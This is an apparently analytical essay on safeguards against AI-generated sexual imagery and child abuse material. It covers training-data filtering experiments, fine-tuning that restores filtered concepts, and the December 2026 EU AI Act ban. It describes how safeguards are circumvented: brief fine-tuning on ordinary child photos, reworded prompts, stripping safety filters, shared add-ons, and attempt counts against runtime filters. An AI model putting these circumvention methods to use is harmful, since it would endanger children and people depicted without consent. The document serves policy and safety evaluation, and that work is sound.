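The main argument against publishing a model's weights is that developers can't correct their mistakes, because removing the model from a hosting site doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Stability AI released version 2.0, with its filtered training data, in November 2022. About two years later, people were still choosing the older version 1.5, which had more than three million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Some users had complained that filtering made version 2.0's pictures worse, and version 1.5 also had the appeal of many add-ons.

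New releases evidently can make the problem worse. Uploads of celebrity models on Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out, and by December 44 percent of new Flux add-ons there depicted identifiable people. The site was growing anyway, so Flux may not account for the whole increase. Supporters of open release can argue that the damage from models already released is done, and that withholding the next one would protect few people. That argument is reasonable for a model no better than those already in circulation, but much weaker for one that makes realistic fakes easier to produce.

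Developers could keep many of the benefits by releasing models in stages. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, described this option in 2024. A developer gives access to a few people first, then to more as it learns how they use the model. Stability AI gave researchers the first Stable Diffusion only weeks before everyone else. A longer trial would give testers time to find problems while the developer could still retrain the model. It would also give the developer evidence of its precautions under the EU ban, which doesn't exempt open releases. But independent researchers and small companies would have to wait, and somebody would have to decide who gets early access. Testers could also leak the weights and end the trial early, and that risk grows with each person who has a copy.

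## Removing children from training data: an experiment

Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which limited what the public model could learn. Child-safety organisations have since recommended that developers also keep pictures of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual material, in the hope that a model trained without pictures of children can't produce images of them being abused.

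Companies pledged to act on this recommendation before anyone had tested it. Creţu and colleagues then trained image models with and without pictures of children. The models trained without them still produced images of children after a few attempts, and under an hour of fine-tuning undid most of the effect of the filtering.

### Abuse images in the training data

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B, parts of which Stability AI and its partners had used to train Stable Diffusion. He compared the dataset with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, looked for similar pictures, and ran classifiers to find uncatalogued material. He found more than 3,000 suspected instances, and outside organisations confirmed about a third, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual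 Abuse* (2024).

LAION-5B consists of links, so developers have to download the pictures themselves. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had CSAM, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. LAION, the German non-profit that published the dataset, took it offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, prepared with the Internet Watch Foundation and other organisations (LAION, 2024). LAION had removed 2,236 links, fewer than one in two million.

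Deleting these links keeps developers from downloading and reusing records of real abuse. It probably has little effect on what a model can generate, because the model can still combine ordinary pictures of children with adult pornography.

Searching for known abuse images can also produce many false alarms. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported in January that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in data collected for its models. Amazon (2026) wrote to the US Senate in April that its software had flagged 1,098,047 items in 2025, of which human reviewers confirmed 4,376, or 0.4 percent. The company had removed every flagged item before training. A developer with billions of pictures can discard a million with little loss, but Amazon had also reported every item to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children,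 and had to retract almost all the reports.

In April 2024 ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, signed the Safety by Design principles drawn up with Thorn and All Tech Is Human (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). They promised to detect CSAM in their training data, remove it and report it. They also said they are "committed to addressing the risk" of having both pornography and depictions of children in the data for an image, video or audio generator, but this doesn't clearly oblige them to remove either.

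*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collected the companies' own accounts of their progress for Thorn, which did not audit them. Google, Meta and OpenAI described removing CSAM, but not separating depictions of children from lawful adult material. Metaphysic, which makes video effects for film studios, did describe separating them. It said its detector for sexual content was about 95 percent accurate and its age estimation generally performed worse. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred to their own separate reports, so other companies may take the same step.

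### Measuring how hard a model is to misuse

Creţu and colleagues define a model's security with a game, an idea they take from cryptography. An adversary receives a model, which they may alter, then chooses a prompt and generates a picture. They win if the picture shows what they wanted. The researchers can make winning harder by also requiring a realistic picture, a child of a certain age or the likeness of a particular child.

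Nobody can prove that a model will never lose this game, because there are too many prompts to try. But researchers can estimate how long a given adversary would need, using the same formula as for repeated attempts to get past a runtime filter, 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. *Q* is the smallest number of attempts *n* for which this chance of at least one success reaches a chosen level α. Solving for *n* gives

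*Q* = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − *r*), rounded up,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers set α at 95 percent. If a quarter of attempts succeed, the formula gives ln(0.05) / ln(0.75) = 10.4, so the adversary needs 11 attempts. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, they need 299.

Even 299 attempts provide little protection. If the adversary's computer takes five seconds to make a picture and check it, they will finish in about 25 minutes. The total time is

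*t*₁ + *t*₂*Q*,

where *t*₁ is the time needed to alter the model and *t*₂ the time for each attempt. The researchers suggest that a developer might aim for a total of, for example, 20 years. At five seconds per attempt, that is about 126 million attempts, so *r* would have to be below roughly one in 42 million.

For a public model, *t*₁ matters most. An adversary who can quickly raise *r* by fine-tuning the model doesn't need to be patient. The independence assumption also tends to favour the developer, because people learn from failed attempts and change their requests.

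### Finding the children

A filter can remove only the pictures of children that it detects. Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 methods of detecting children. Some estimated age from faces, some searched captions for words, and others used an AI model to identify what the picture showed. The researchers compared the results with labels that people had assigned.

They used what they could still download of two public datasets: about 2.3 million captioned pictures of all kinds from CC3M, and about 34 million pictures with human faces from LAION-Face. On CC3M, the methods that found the most children in each category performed as follows:

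| Information used | Child pictures found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

In the hand-labelled sample of about 10,000 pictures, the final improvement, adding the caption, found around 100 more pictures of children but wrongly flagged almost 2,000 more pictures without any. Nearly two-thirds of the pictures the combined method flagged showed no child.

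The most effective method would have cost about $23,400 to run on LAION-Face and taken more than 30 years processing pictures one at a time. The researchers chose a cheaper method that found 87.3 percent of the pictures of children. It removed more than a quarter of the dataset but left an estimated 518,776 pictures of children.

That number is imprecise because it rests on about 30 missed pictures in a sample of 2,000. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 350,000 to 740,000. A filter of similar quality would leave millions of pictures of children in a training set of billions. A wealthy company could pay people to check more of the pictures, but few developers could afford to check them all.

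### What the filtered models could still draw

The researchers next trained image models from scratch on both datasets, with and without the filter. Like Kale and colleagues, they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses, in which the glasses take the place of the sexual content. To draw such a picture, a model trained with the filter has to combine a child, which the filter was meant to remove, with glasses, which the model can still learn from the remaining images.

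Paid raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses and estimated the child's age. The table gives the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of success and the average estimated age of the children in the successful pictures.

| Model | Attempts, CC3M | Attempts, LAION-Face | Average age, CC3M | Average age, LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Baseline | Baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
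| Filtered, prompts from the researchers | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, prompts improved by software | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned on pictures of children | One more than baseline | Same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Filtering made the task harder, but not hard enough to stop anyone. If it takes 12 attempts, between 22 and 24 percent of attempts succeed. Software that automatically improved the prompts raised the success rate.

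Filtering had a clearer effect on age. After adjusting for image style and quality, the researchers found that the children in images generated by the filtered models looked at least six years older. The number of attempts therefore understates the filter's effect, because anyone under 18 counted as a child. The adversary would presumably have needed more attempts if the game had required a seven-year-old. But a filter does not prevent CSAM if the model can still generate images of 15-year-olds.

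Fine-tuning removed most of this protection. The researchers used 1,000 ordinary pictures of children, which are much easier to obtain than abuse material, and the process took 16 minutes on one graphics processor. The models needed no pictures of children in glasses, because they could already generate glasses. After fine-tuning, the children still looked about three years older than those from the unfiltered models, so the filter still had some effect.

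The researchers also trained the models to generate pictures of three particular children, all actors. This is the part of the experiment closest to making a fake image of a classmate. Filtering made no statistically significant difference to whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses or whether raters recognised the child. The test used only five raters, all from the research team, so it could have missed a modest effect.

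A better detector might make direct prompting harder, but it probably wouldn't prevent fine-tuning. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers tested an early version of Stable Diffusion on a Pokémon character released after the model was trained. They couldn't get the model to draw the character from its name or from descriptions. After they fine-tuned the model on 200 pictures, 87 of 100 attempts showed the character wearing glasses. When they gave the character a scrambled name, 85 of 100 attempts worked, but they also had to fine-tune the part of the model that reads the prompt.

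The character resembles a small cat, and the model had already learned the concepts of cats and cartoons, so the character was fairly easy to add. But a child isn't an entirely new concept either for a model trained on images of millions of adults.

### Other pictures that changed

Filtering out children also removes many pictures of their surroundings and the people with them. Creţu and colleagues checked what this did to pictures of playgrounds, women and mothers.

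The model trained on filtered LAION-Face data had more difficulty drawing playgrounds. Every picture in that dataset contains a face, and faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds too. Filtering CC3M, where many pictures show no people, had no such effect.

Removing children from either dataset didn't make the models worse at drawing women, and sometimes made them better at drawing mothers, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers were simpler. But mothers looked older, and the filtered LAION-Face model more often drew women and mothers as paintings or in some other artistic style. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings, though they didn't measure this.

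A filter with fewer false alarms solved some of these problems and caused others. Models trained on LAION-Face no longer made mothers look older, but models trained on CC3M had more trouble drawing playgrounds and drew mothers in a more stylised way. Scores on a standard measure of overall image quality mostly didn't change significantly, so a developer who relied on that measure alone could easily miss these effects.

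Most developers could probably accept these losses in return for reliable protection against CSAM. An earlier team removed all people from its training data, not just children, and could not get the resulting model to draw anyone. That solves the problem, but few customers would want such a model.

### From glasses to abuse imagery

The experiment used small models with the design of the first Stable Diffusion, from 2022. Commercial models train on far more pictures. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective for these models, because a detector that misses a fixed share of the pictures of children leaves more of them in a larger dataset, and because better models combine concepts more easily.

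Their results fit this argument, since the adversary needed 12 attempts on the smaller dataset and 9 on the larger one. But two datasets are too few to establish a trend, especially when one consists entirely of pictures with faces. A large company might also build a much better detector than the researchers could.

Using glasses as a stand-in for sexual content adds more uncertainty. Glasses cover a small part of the face, and many people in ordinary pictures wear them. Sexual content involves bodies and poses, and abuse images may not show a face at all. A small model could succeed with glasses and fail with the harmful combination. The researchers acknowledge this, but the law prevents them from checking.

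The researchers also removed only one of the two concepts, children, from the training data. If a developer filtered out both children and sexual content, an adversary would have to restore both and then get the model to combine them. The Pokémon test suggests this is possible, but it might take considerably more work than restoring only the concept of children.

The experiment therefore does not show how easily a filtered commercial model would produce CSAM. But developers who rely on filtering now need to do more than pledge to filter. They need to explain why filtering would prevent abuse imagery when it failed to prevent images of a child in glasses.

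Filtering the training data may still be useful for hosted models, where it can reinforce other safeguards. Suppose that an unfiltered model produces a forbidden picture in 70 percent of attempts, and that a runtime filter blocks 99 percent of those pictures. An adversary then needs 427 attempts for a 95 percent chance of success. If filtering the training data reduces the 70 percent to 23 percent, the adversary needs 1,301 attempts. If the developer closes each account after three attempts, the adversary needs about 430 accounts instead of about 140.

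This calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which may be slightly optimistic given OpenAI's test of its two filters. The researchers didn't test combinations of safeguards. They warn that offenders are highly motivated and can open many accounts, so developers shouldn't judge the difficulty by what would discourage an average user.

### Why text models held out longer

Filtering worked much better in a study of language models. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. Their strictest filter discarded 8 to 10 percent of the documents. The resulting models did much worse than the unfiltered model on questions about potentially dangerous biology, but about as well on other subjects.

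The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about these threats. They used about 300 million tokens, or word fragments, which took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. The filtered models substantially resisted this fine-tuning for 10,000 steps, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one such safeguard but restored none of the filtered models' missing knowledge.

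Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite this study in support of careful data curation. But its evidence comes from text about biology, and the experiment with children in glasses produced nearly the opposite result.

One possible explanation is that the text filter was more thorough. Its strictest version discarded every document with at least two suspicious terms, while the image filter missed hundreds of thousands of children. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning succeeded in the Pokémon test even though the model's original training data didn't include the character.

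The supply of material for fine-tuning probably matters more. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think the main obstacle may be finding good material, and suggest that collecting it could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. Ordinary pictures of children, by contrast, are plentiful and free.

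The two tasks also differ in how much a model can draw on related knowledge. A model needs a specific fact to answer a detailed question about a virus, and it usually can't work that fact out from general biology. It can draw a child by reusing most of what it knows about drawing adults, and a few hundred pictures may be enough to teach it the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues use a similar distinction to explain why filtering has worked poorly against toxic language. They suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies that don't depend on such knowledge. Drawing children isn't quite a tendency in their sense, but a child's appearance seems closer to something a model can learn from many sources than to a rare scientific fact.

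Some of the difference may also come from the tests, because restoring expert knowledge is harder than producing one recognisable picture. An image counted as a success if a rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses. The language models had to answer specialised questions, and the researchers had removed many questions whose answers a model could guess without knowing the subject.

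The filtered text models could still use the missing information when the researchers included it in the prompt. Combining this with fine-tuning defeated every defence they tested. Uploading a photo of a child for editing presumably has a similar effect, because the photo supplies much of what the filter removed. The experiment with glasses tested only pictures made from written prompts, so it may overstate how well filtering would work against nudifiers, which start from a photo.

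Nobody has compared the two kinds of model under the same conditions. A useful next experiment would remove something harmless, distinctive and hard to find pictures of from an image model's training data, then fine-tune the model to depict it. If the model learned slowly, that would suggest that the supply of material explains much of the difference. If it learned as quickly as in the Pokémon experiment, the nature of image models would be a more likely explanation.

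### Removing sexual content instead

Developers could instead remove sexual content from the training data and keep images of children. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children because "sexually explicit conduct" is harder to define, but Metaphysic found sexual content easier to detect than age. Removing sexual content would also leave playgrounds and family photos in the dataset and help protect adults, which removing children does not do.

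Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, looked at what people did with Stable Diffusion after Stability AI tried this. They counted altered versions of the models on a large sharing site, using its tags for sexual content:

| Model family | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x (2022) | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered, from November 2022) | 186 | 20 |
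| Stable Diffusion XL (July 2023) | 19,015 | 69 |

The filtered models had about 200 times fewer sexual variants than the first generation. Judging by the ratios, they also had about 80 times fewer variants of other kinds, roughly 930 compared with 76,000. Most of the difference therefore arose because few people built anything on version 2. The filter may have contributed, since users complained about it, but Kamachee and colleagues note that changes in the model's design and people's preferences may have too.

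Users who disliked the filter could also keep using version 1.5, and many did. The figures are good evidence that filtering can make a particular model less attractive for making sexual content, but they don't show that people made less of it overall. The filter was also incomplete, since later studies found that version 2 could still produce explicit pictures.

Stability AI seems to have put explicit pictures back into the training data for Stable Diffusion XL. The company's technical report doesn't describe how it handled them, but Kamachee and colleagues infer their return from the rise in sexual use. A company that filters its data may lose users to competitors that don't, which is a reason for governments to apply the same requirement to all developers.

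These figures can be consistent with the fine-tuning experiment, because few people may bother to alter a model even when it is easy, especially if a more convenient one is available. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the inconvenience of altering a model reduces harm even if some people do it anyway. But one skilled person can restore the missing content and publish the result for everyone else. Filtering would therefore work much better if sharing sites removed these altered versions promptly.

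A developer's statement that it filtered its data is also weak evidence of how well it did so. Alibaba wrote one sentence about filtering sexual content in a technical report on one of its public video models, and the model still became a leading choice for making such content. Kamachee and colleagues examined the documentation of ten popular families of public video models and wrote to all the developers. They found only one other developer that said it had filtered sexual content, in an email without details.

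None of the ten reported testing whether fine-tuning would bring sexual content back. Developers could run that test before they publish the weights, without breaking the ban on generating CSAM, by using lawful pictures of adults.

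## The EU ban of December 2026 and its test of reasonable safeguards

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 December 2026, point (ba) has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery, and point (bb) has banned systems that make CSAM. Both bans can apply to a general-purpose product if its safeguards are too weak, so developers who offer image generators in the EU have a legal reason to find out how well their safeguards work.

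The regulation sets no maximum failure rate. The binding text requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, but under recital 12, one of the regulation's introductory explanatory passages, safeguards that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood are enough. How strict the requirement is in practice depends largely on which phrase regulators and courts follow.

### A ban inside a simplification package

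In late 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments meant to make the AI Act easier to comply with. A few weeks later, large numbers of sexualised images made with Grok spread on X, and lawmakers added a ban to the package. The member states' governments adopted their position on 13 March and Parliament adopted its own on 26 March, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The vote was on the whole package, so it doesn't measure support for the ban alone.

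Existing law had left a gap. Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, explain that the Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, so it could apply to Grok on X but not to a standalone nudifier. The AI Act already required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks, but developers could decide whether to include intimate imagery. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the package through Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty".

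*AI Omnibus deal*, from European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-rights groups, accepts that the harms are severe but objects that lawmakers put the bans into a file presented as technical simplification when the AI Act has its own procedure for reviewing prohibited practices. In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), Amnesty International, Access Now and other organisations joined it in calling the package a rollback of safeguards. They object mainly to the rest of the package, which delays other protections. A separate review would have given lawmakers more time to define the new test, but nudifiers would have stayed legal for longer.

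### Which images count

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's consent. The intimate parts listed in Recital 12 are the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. "Realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so a believable nude of a real woman would count even if the setting were impossible, such as the surface of the moon, but an obvious cartoon of her would not.

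Soares (2026) writes in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* that a person can be identifiable through a name, a location or an online account as well as a face. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's rights advocate quoted in the article, thinks the requirement that a person be identifiable will still make it harder for victims to get protection.

The ban leaves out many of the pictures that prompted it. Seck and Maier warned in March that it would not necessarily cover images of women in bikinis, like those Grok made. The final recital does exclude partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. It also excludes pictures that remove a Muslim woman's hijab, unless they expose her in some other way.

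Paragraph 1b exempts edits to existing intimate pictures that don't expose more of the person's body or change the sexual activity shown. Recital 12 gives changing the background or brightness as examples. The exemption applies only to point (ba), so it doesn't cover using AI to enhance an image of child abuse.

For CSAM, point (bb) borrows the definitions in a 2011 EU directive, and consent is irrelevant. Köver (2026) notes in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that this includes synthetic depictions. An exception applies where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which protects people with a legitimate reason to handle such material. Recital 13 mentions police work and red teaming to check that a system complies with the ban. In a country without this defence, a developer might have to show that its safeguards work while criminal law forbids the most direct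 way of testing them.

### Two ways to break the ban

Paragraph 1a limits the ban on supplying AI systems to two situations:

- **Purpose.** The system is intended to make the forbidden material.
- **Weak safeguards.** The forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

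The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by how its provider advertises and describes the system. A company that promotes an "undress" button will therefore have trouble arguing that its product is intended as a general photo editor.

Under the second option, regulators must consider the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and features. Abuse is easy to foresee if a service accepts photos of strangers and can generate realistic nudes. The word "reproducible" seems to exclude a one-off result, although the regulation doesn't specify how often the result must recur.

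It is also unclear whether regulators should judge reproducibility with the safeguards switched on. If they do, a service with good filters might fall outside the ban before regulators assess whether those filters are adequate, and the second half of the test would add little. It makes more sense to ask first what the system could produce without its filters, and then whether the filters are good enough. On that reading, the legality of most capable image generators depends on their safeguards.

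Köver reads the ban as applying only to the part of a general-purpose system that generates the forbidden content. Under that reading, a chatbot company with inadequate image filters could comply by switching off photo editing rather than withdrawing the whole chatbot.

Deployers violate paragraph 1a only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. This includes misusing a lawful system or getting around its safeguards. An advertising agency that makes ordinary pictures with an unsafe generator doesn't break the ban, and neither does one that gets a nude image by accident. The generator's provider might still be liable.

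The ban probably does not cover people who generate such images for personal use, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity, and paragraph 1a mentions only deployers. Alexandersson (2026), in the Swedish digital-rights commentary *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, disagrees and writes that anyone who generates them on a home computer breaks the ban. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate would more likely fall under national criminal law, which Alexandersson also expects to handle most private cases.

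National criminal law may also leave gaps. Seck and Maier explain that from 2027 an EU directive on violence against women will require all member states to criminalise producing such images and then making them accessible to the public. Someone who makes a fake and keeps it private may therefore fall outside both the directive and the new ban.

### When safeguards are adequate

Recital 12 lists examples of safeguards: data cleaning, refusal training, controls on prompts and outputs, content filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and a way for people to report material and get a response. These cover nearly every point at which a developer can act. The list is optional, and a developer doesn't need to adopt all of it.

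The measures must be reasonable for the particular system. They count as adequate if they are in line with the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of forbidden material. Developers must also account for misuse they know about or can reasonably foresee, including by users who get around the safeguards without significant technical modification, for example by rewording a refused request.

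Because the state of the art changes, a filter that was among the best in 2026 may be inadequate two years later, even if it still works as well as before. This gives developers a reason to keep improving their safeguards, but makes it hard for a small company to know when it has done enough. The requirement that measures be reasonable for the specific system may give such a company some leeway.

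The measures must also demonstrably reduce the risk, so matching competitors isn't enough if everyone's safeguards are poor. A rule in the terms of use could count as a usage restriction, but a developer would struggle to show that the rule alone reduces abuse. Euronews wrote that providers had to prove by 2 December that their systems met the standard. Paragraph 1a doesn't assign the burden of proof, but a company with no test results would be in a weak position if a regulator asked for them.

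### "Reliably prevent" or "sufficiently reduce"

Paragraph 1a requires safeguards "to reliably prevent" the material. Read strictly, this could mean that safeguards must almost never fail. The phrase "sufficiently reduce" allows some failures, as long as they are few enough.

In EU law, courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't override an article. A victim's lawyer could therefore argue that "reliably prevent" is the standard and that the recital can't weaken it. The developer's lawyer would answer that the article requires only *reasonable and adequate* measures aimed at reliable prevention, and that the recital explains what those words mean.

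The developer has the better argument, at least against a standard of zero failures. Seck and Maier point out that no safeguard can fully prevent these images, and that the earlier drafts recognised this. A zero-failure standard would make the word "reasonable" pointless and would ban almost every general image generator capable of realistic nudity, even though recital 12 expressly leaves providers free to develop the technical capability.

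The regulation doesn't require safeguards to stop every abusive request, but it doesn't set an acceptable failure rate either. "Reliably" must still add something, because a filter that stops half of all abusive requests reduces abuse considerably but isn't reliable. The regulation leaves regulators to decide how much better than that a filter must be.

### Fixing what gets through

Under the weak-safeguards test, a developer has to prevent misuse and also correct any misuse that it observes or that others report. A company with a good overall success rate can still break the ban if users discover a wording that gets past its filters and it ignores the problem.

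Providers that keep control of their systems, for instance by offering them through a website, may be expected to track and report misuse, within the limits of privacy law. Recital 12 makes more allowance for open releases. When people get around the safeguards, the provider's response has to be reasonable given how it released and distributed the system.

The regulation can't require developers to repair copies they can't reach, but a developer could publish a corrected version, stop offering the old one and ask sharing sites to remove abusive variants. The allowance for the method of release appears in the sentence about correction, and it doesn't exempt open releases from having adequate safeguards in the first place.

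### What consent has to look like

Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the particular image being made or altered. A woman who posts a holiday photo has not agreed to a nude version of it, and a model who agreed to one nude image has not necessarily agreed to another.

According to recital 12, a system intended for intimate images of real people should have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted. The system must also comply with data protection law. The recital mentions virtual clothes-fitting and medical simulations as possible lawful uses, and allows for doctors treating patients who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency.

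In *Addition to the AI Act*, a brief for the human-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had asked for a broader rule that would require apps to obtain consent for any depiction of a real person, with exceptions for art and satire. The final ban covers only intimate and sexually explicit depictions, so someone can make a harmless birthday picture of a friend without documenting consent.

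Checking consent has its own risks. If a service compared each uploaded photo with a live selfie and an identity document, it would end up with a database linking people's legal names to nude pictures of them. Seck and Maier warn that identity checks could particularly endanger sex workers. A service could reduce the danger by deleting the documents after the check, but it would still have to keep enough evidence to show consent later.

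Silvia Semenzin, a researcher on digital violence quoted by Soares, argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence. The recital moves in this direction for services built to make intimate images, but it doesn't create a general rule for disputes between victims and users.

### A nudifier with a tick-box

Suppose a website lets users upload a photo and receive a nude version. Users first tick a box saying that the person in the photo has agreed, and the terms of use forbid uploads without consent.

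This website almost certainly breaks the ban. Its owner could argue that its purpose is to make *consensual* nudes, which point (ba) allows. But only the uploader ticks the box, so the site has no reliable way to get consent from the person depicted. Even if a regulator accepted that purpose, non-consensual images would be an obvious and repeatable result, and the box wouldn't be an adequate safeguard.

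Anyone who turns a model into a nudifier and offers it to the public is supplying their own AI system, so the ban applies to them even if another company developed the underlying model.

The site might become lawful if it required the person in the photo to prove their identity, show that they were an adult and approve each image. It would also need to act on reports that someone had been pressured or impersonated. With these checks, the site would probably lose most of its customers.

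### A general service that misses 2 percent

Suppose a company offers a general image generator on its own servers. It forbids intimate images of real people, and its filters stop 98 percent of abusive requests.

Making such images isn't the product's purpose, so whether the ban applies depends on the safeguards. A 2 percent miss rate is within the range OpenAI has published for its models' handling of sexual content, which is some evidence that the filters match the state of the art. Köver cites OpenAI's and Google's prompt blocking as examples of existing safeguards but notes that users can get around it.

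Whether the company has sufficiently reduced the risk also depends on how many attempts it allows. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of producing a forbidden image, then by the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a user has about a 6 percent chance of getting one in three attempts, 64 percent in 50 and 95 percent in 149. A company that suspends users after a few clear violations could therefore have a good case, while one that allows unlimited attempts could have a poor one, even though both report the same 2 percent.

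Even with that average, one well-known trick could also work every time. A regulator could reasonably call its result reproducible and ask why the company hadn't blocked the trick. If the company fixed the problem promptly and could show test results, it would probably comply. But a court could decide that 2 percent is too high, especially if competitors had reduced their rates to 0.5 percent.

The ban may change little for companies that already have good filters. Markéta Gregorová, an MEP who worked on the package, told Soares that most providers already have measures in place and would face minimal costs. Her claim is more convincing for OpenAI than for xAI, whose filters failed on plain requests at the start of the year.

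### An open-weight release that users can alter in an hour

The last hypothetical product is an image model whose developer filters the training data, trains the model to refuse sexual requests, and publishes the weights. The unaltered model rarely produces forbidden images, but someone with moderate skill can restore its ability to do so with less than an hour of fine-tuning, as researchers restored a model's ability to depict children in their glasses experiment.

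The AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules, but Alexandersson notes that the exemption doesn't extend to Article 5. A developer that has published only a model may still have a defence, because the ban applies to AI *systems*. Recital 97 of the original AI Act treats models as components that become systems only when others, such as a user interface, are added. On this view, the weights alone fall outside the ban, and the first person to build a usable product around them becomes the provider of a system.

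However, developers often publish more than the weights. If they include software that takes a prompt and returns a picture, they have probably supplied a system. This distinction gives developers a strange incentive to leave out the interface, and any filter it contains, because doing so could reduce their legal risk.

It is just as uncertain how the ban applies to add-on files. Alexandersson writes that it isn't obvious whether the ban covers sharing weights, but also that someone who makes an add-on to undress people becomes the provider of a banned system and may not upload the file. These claims can't both be fully right without further explanation, because an add-on is itself a set of weights and is useless without the main model. Its abusive purpose gives regulators more reason to target it, but doesn't make the file a complete system.

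If the release counts as a system, the next issue is whether an hour of fine-tuning is a "significant technical modification". The developer would stress that the user has to collect pictures, run training software and change the weights. A regulator could reply that the process is cheap, quick and well documented. Paragraph 1a doesn't specify whether significance depends on time, cost, skill or the extent of the change.

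If an hour of fine-tuning counts as significant, the developer mainly has to secure the model as released. If it doesn't, the developer needs safeguards that withstand fine-tuning, which nobody has reliably achieved for image models. In that case, the ban would stop most releases of capable open image models in the EU.

The lenient reading seems more likely, because recital 12 mentions that the rules must accommodate open-source releases. But even under that reading, a developer that relies only on a separate safety filter could hardly call its removal a significant modification, since leaving it out may take a user only a moment. And once somebody publishes an add-on that restores sexual content, other users only have to download it, so a regulator could argue that the modification is no longer significant for them, even if making the first add-on was.

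Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued in April that liability should fall on whoever removes the safeguards, not on the original developer. Köver reports that the new rules place it there by treating the altered model as a separate system. That reading is consistent with the exclusion for significant modifications, but neither paragraph 1a nor recitals 10 to 16 state such a rule explicitly. A developer that made its safeguards trivially easy to remove could still have broken the ban.

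The ban is also harder to apply to older models. The AI Act defines placing a system on the market as making it available in the EU for the first time, so the developer of a model published in 2022 could argue that it did this long before the ban. Köver writes that companies had until 2 December to adapt their systems, which implies that existing products must comply. That requirement is easier to apply to a website that is still operating than to an old file that other people keep sharing.

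### Fines that depend on size

Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. Which limit applies depends on its size, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains. If *T* is the company's turnover in euros, the maximum is

- the higher of 35 million and 0.07*T* for large companies, and
- the lower of 35 million and 0.07*T* for small and medium-sized ones, including start-ups.

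A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million, while a small nudifier company with €2 million in sales could face at most €140,000. EU rules generally count a company as small or medium-sized only if it has fewer than 250 staff and no more than €50 million in turnover, although a company with higher turnover can sometimes qualify if its balance sheet is small enough. A small or medium-sized company with a turnover of €50 million could be fined at most €3.5 million.

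The €35 million figure is therefore a poor guide to the risk for most nudifiers. Indicator estimated the entire nudifier business at only about $36 million. A profitable site could treat a 7 percent fine as a business expense unless the authorities also shut the site down. Large companies with general-purpose products face much higher maximum fines, although abusive images are only a small part of what they offer.

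It may make sense for the ban to affect large companies most, because they have identifiable offices and assets and their products reach far more people. But fines are unlikely to be enough to stop small nudifiers, so regulators who want to stop them will need to withdraw their products from the market or cut off access to them.

### Who enforces the ban

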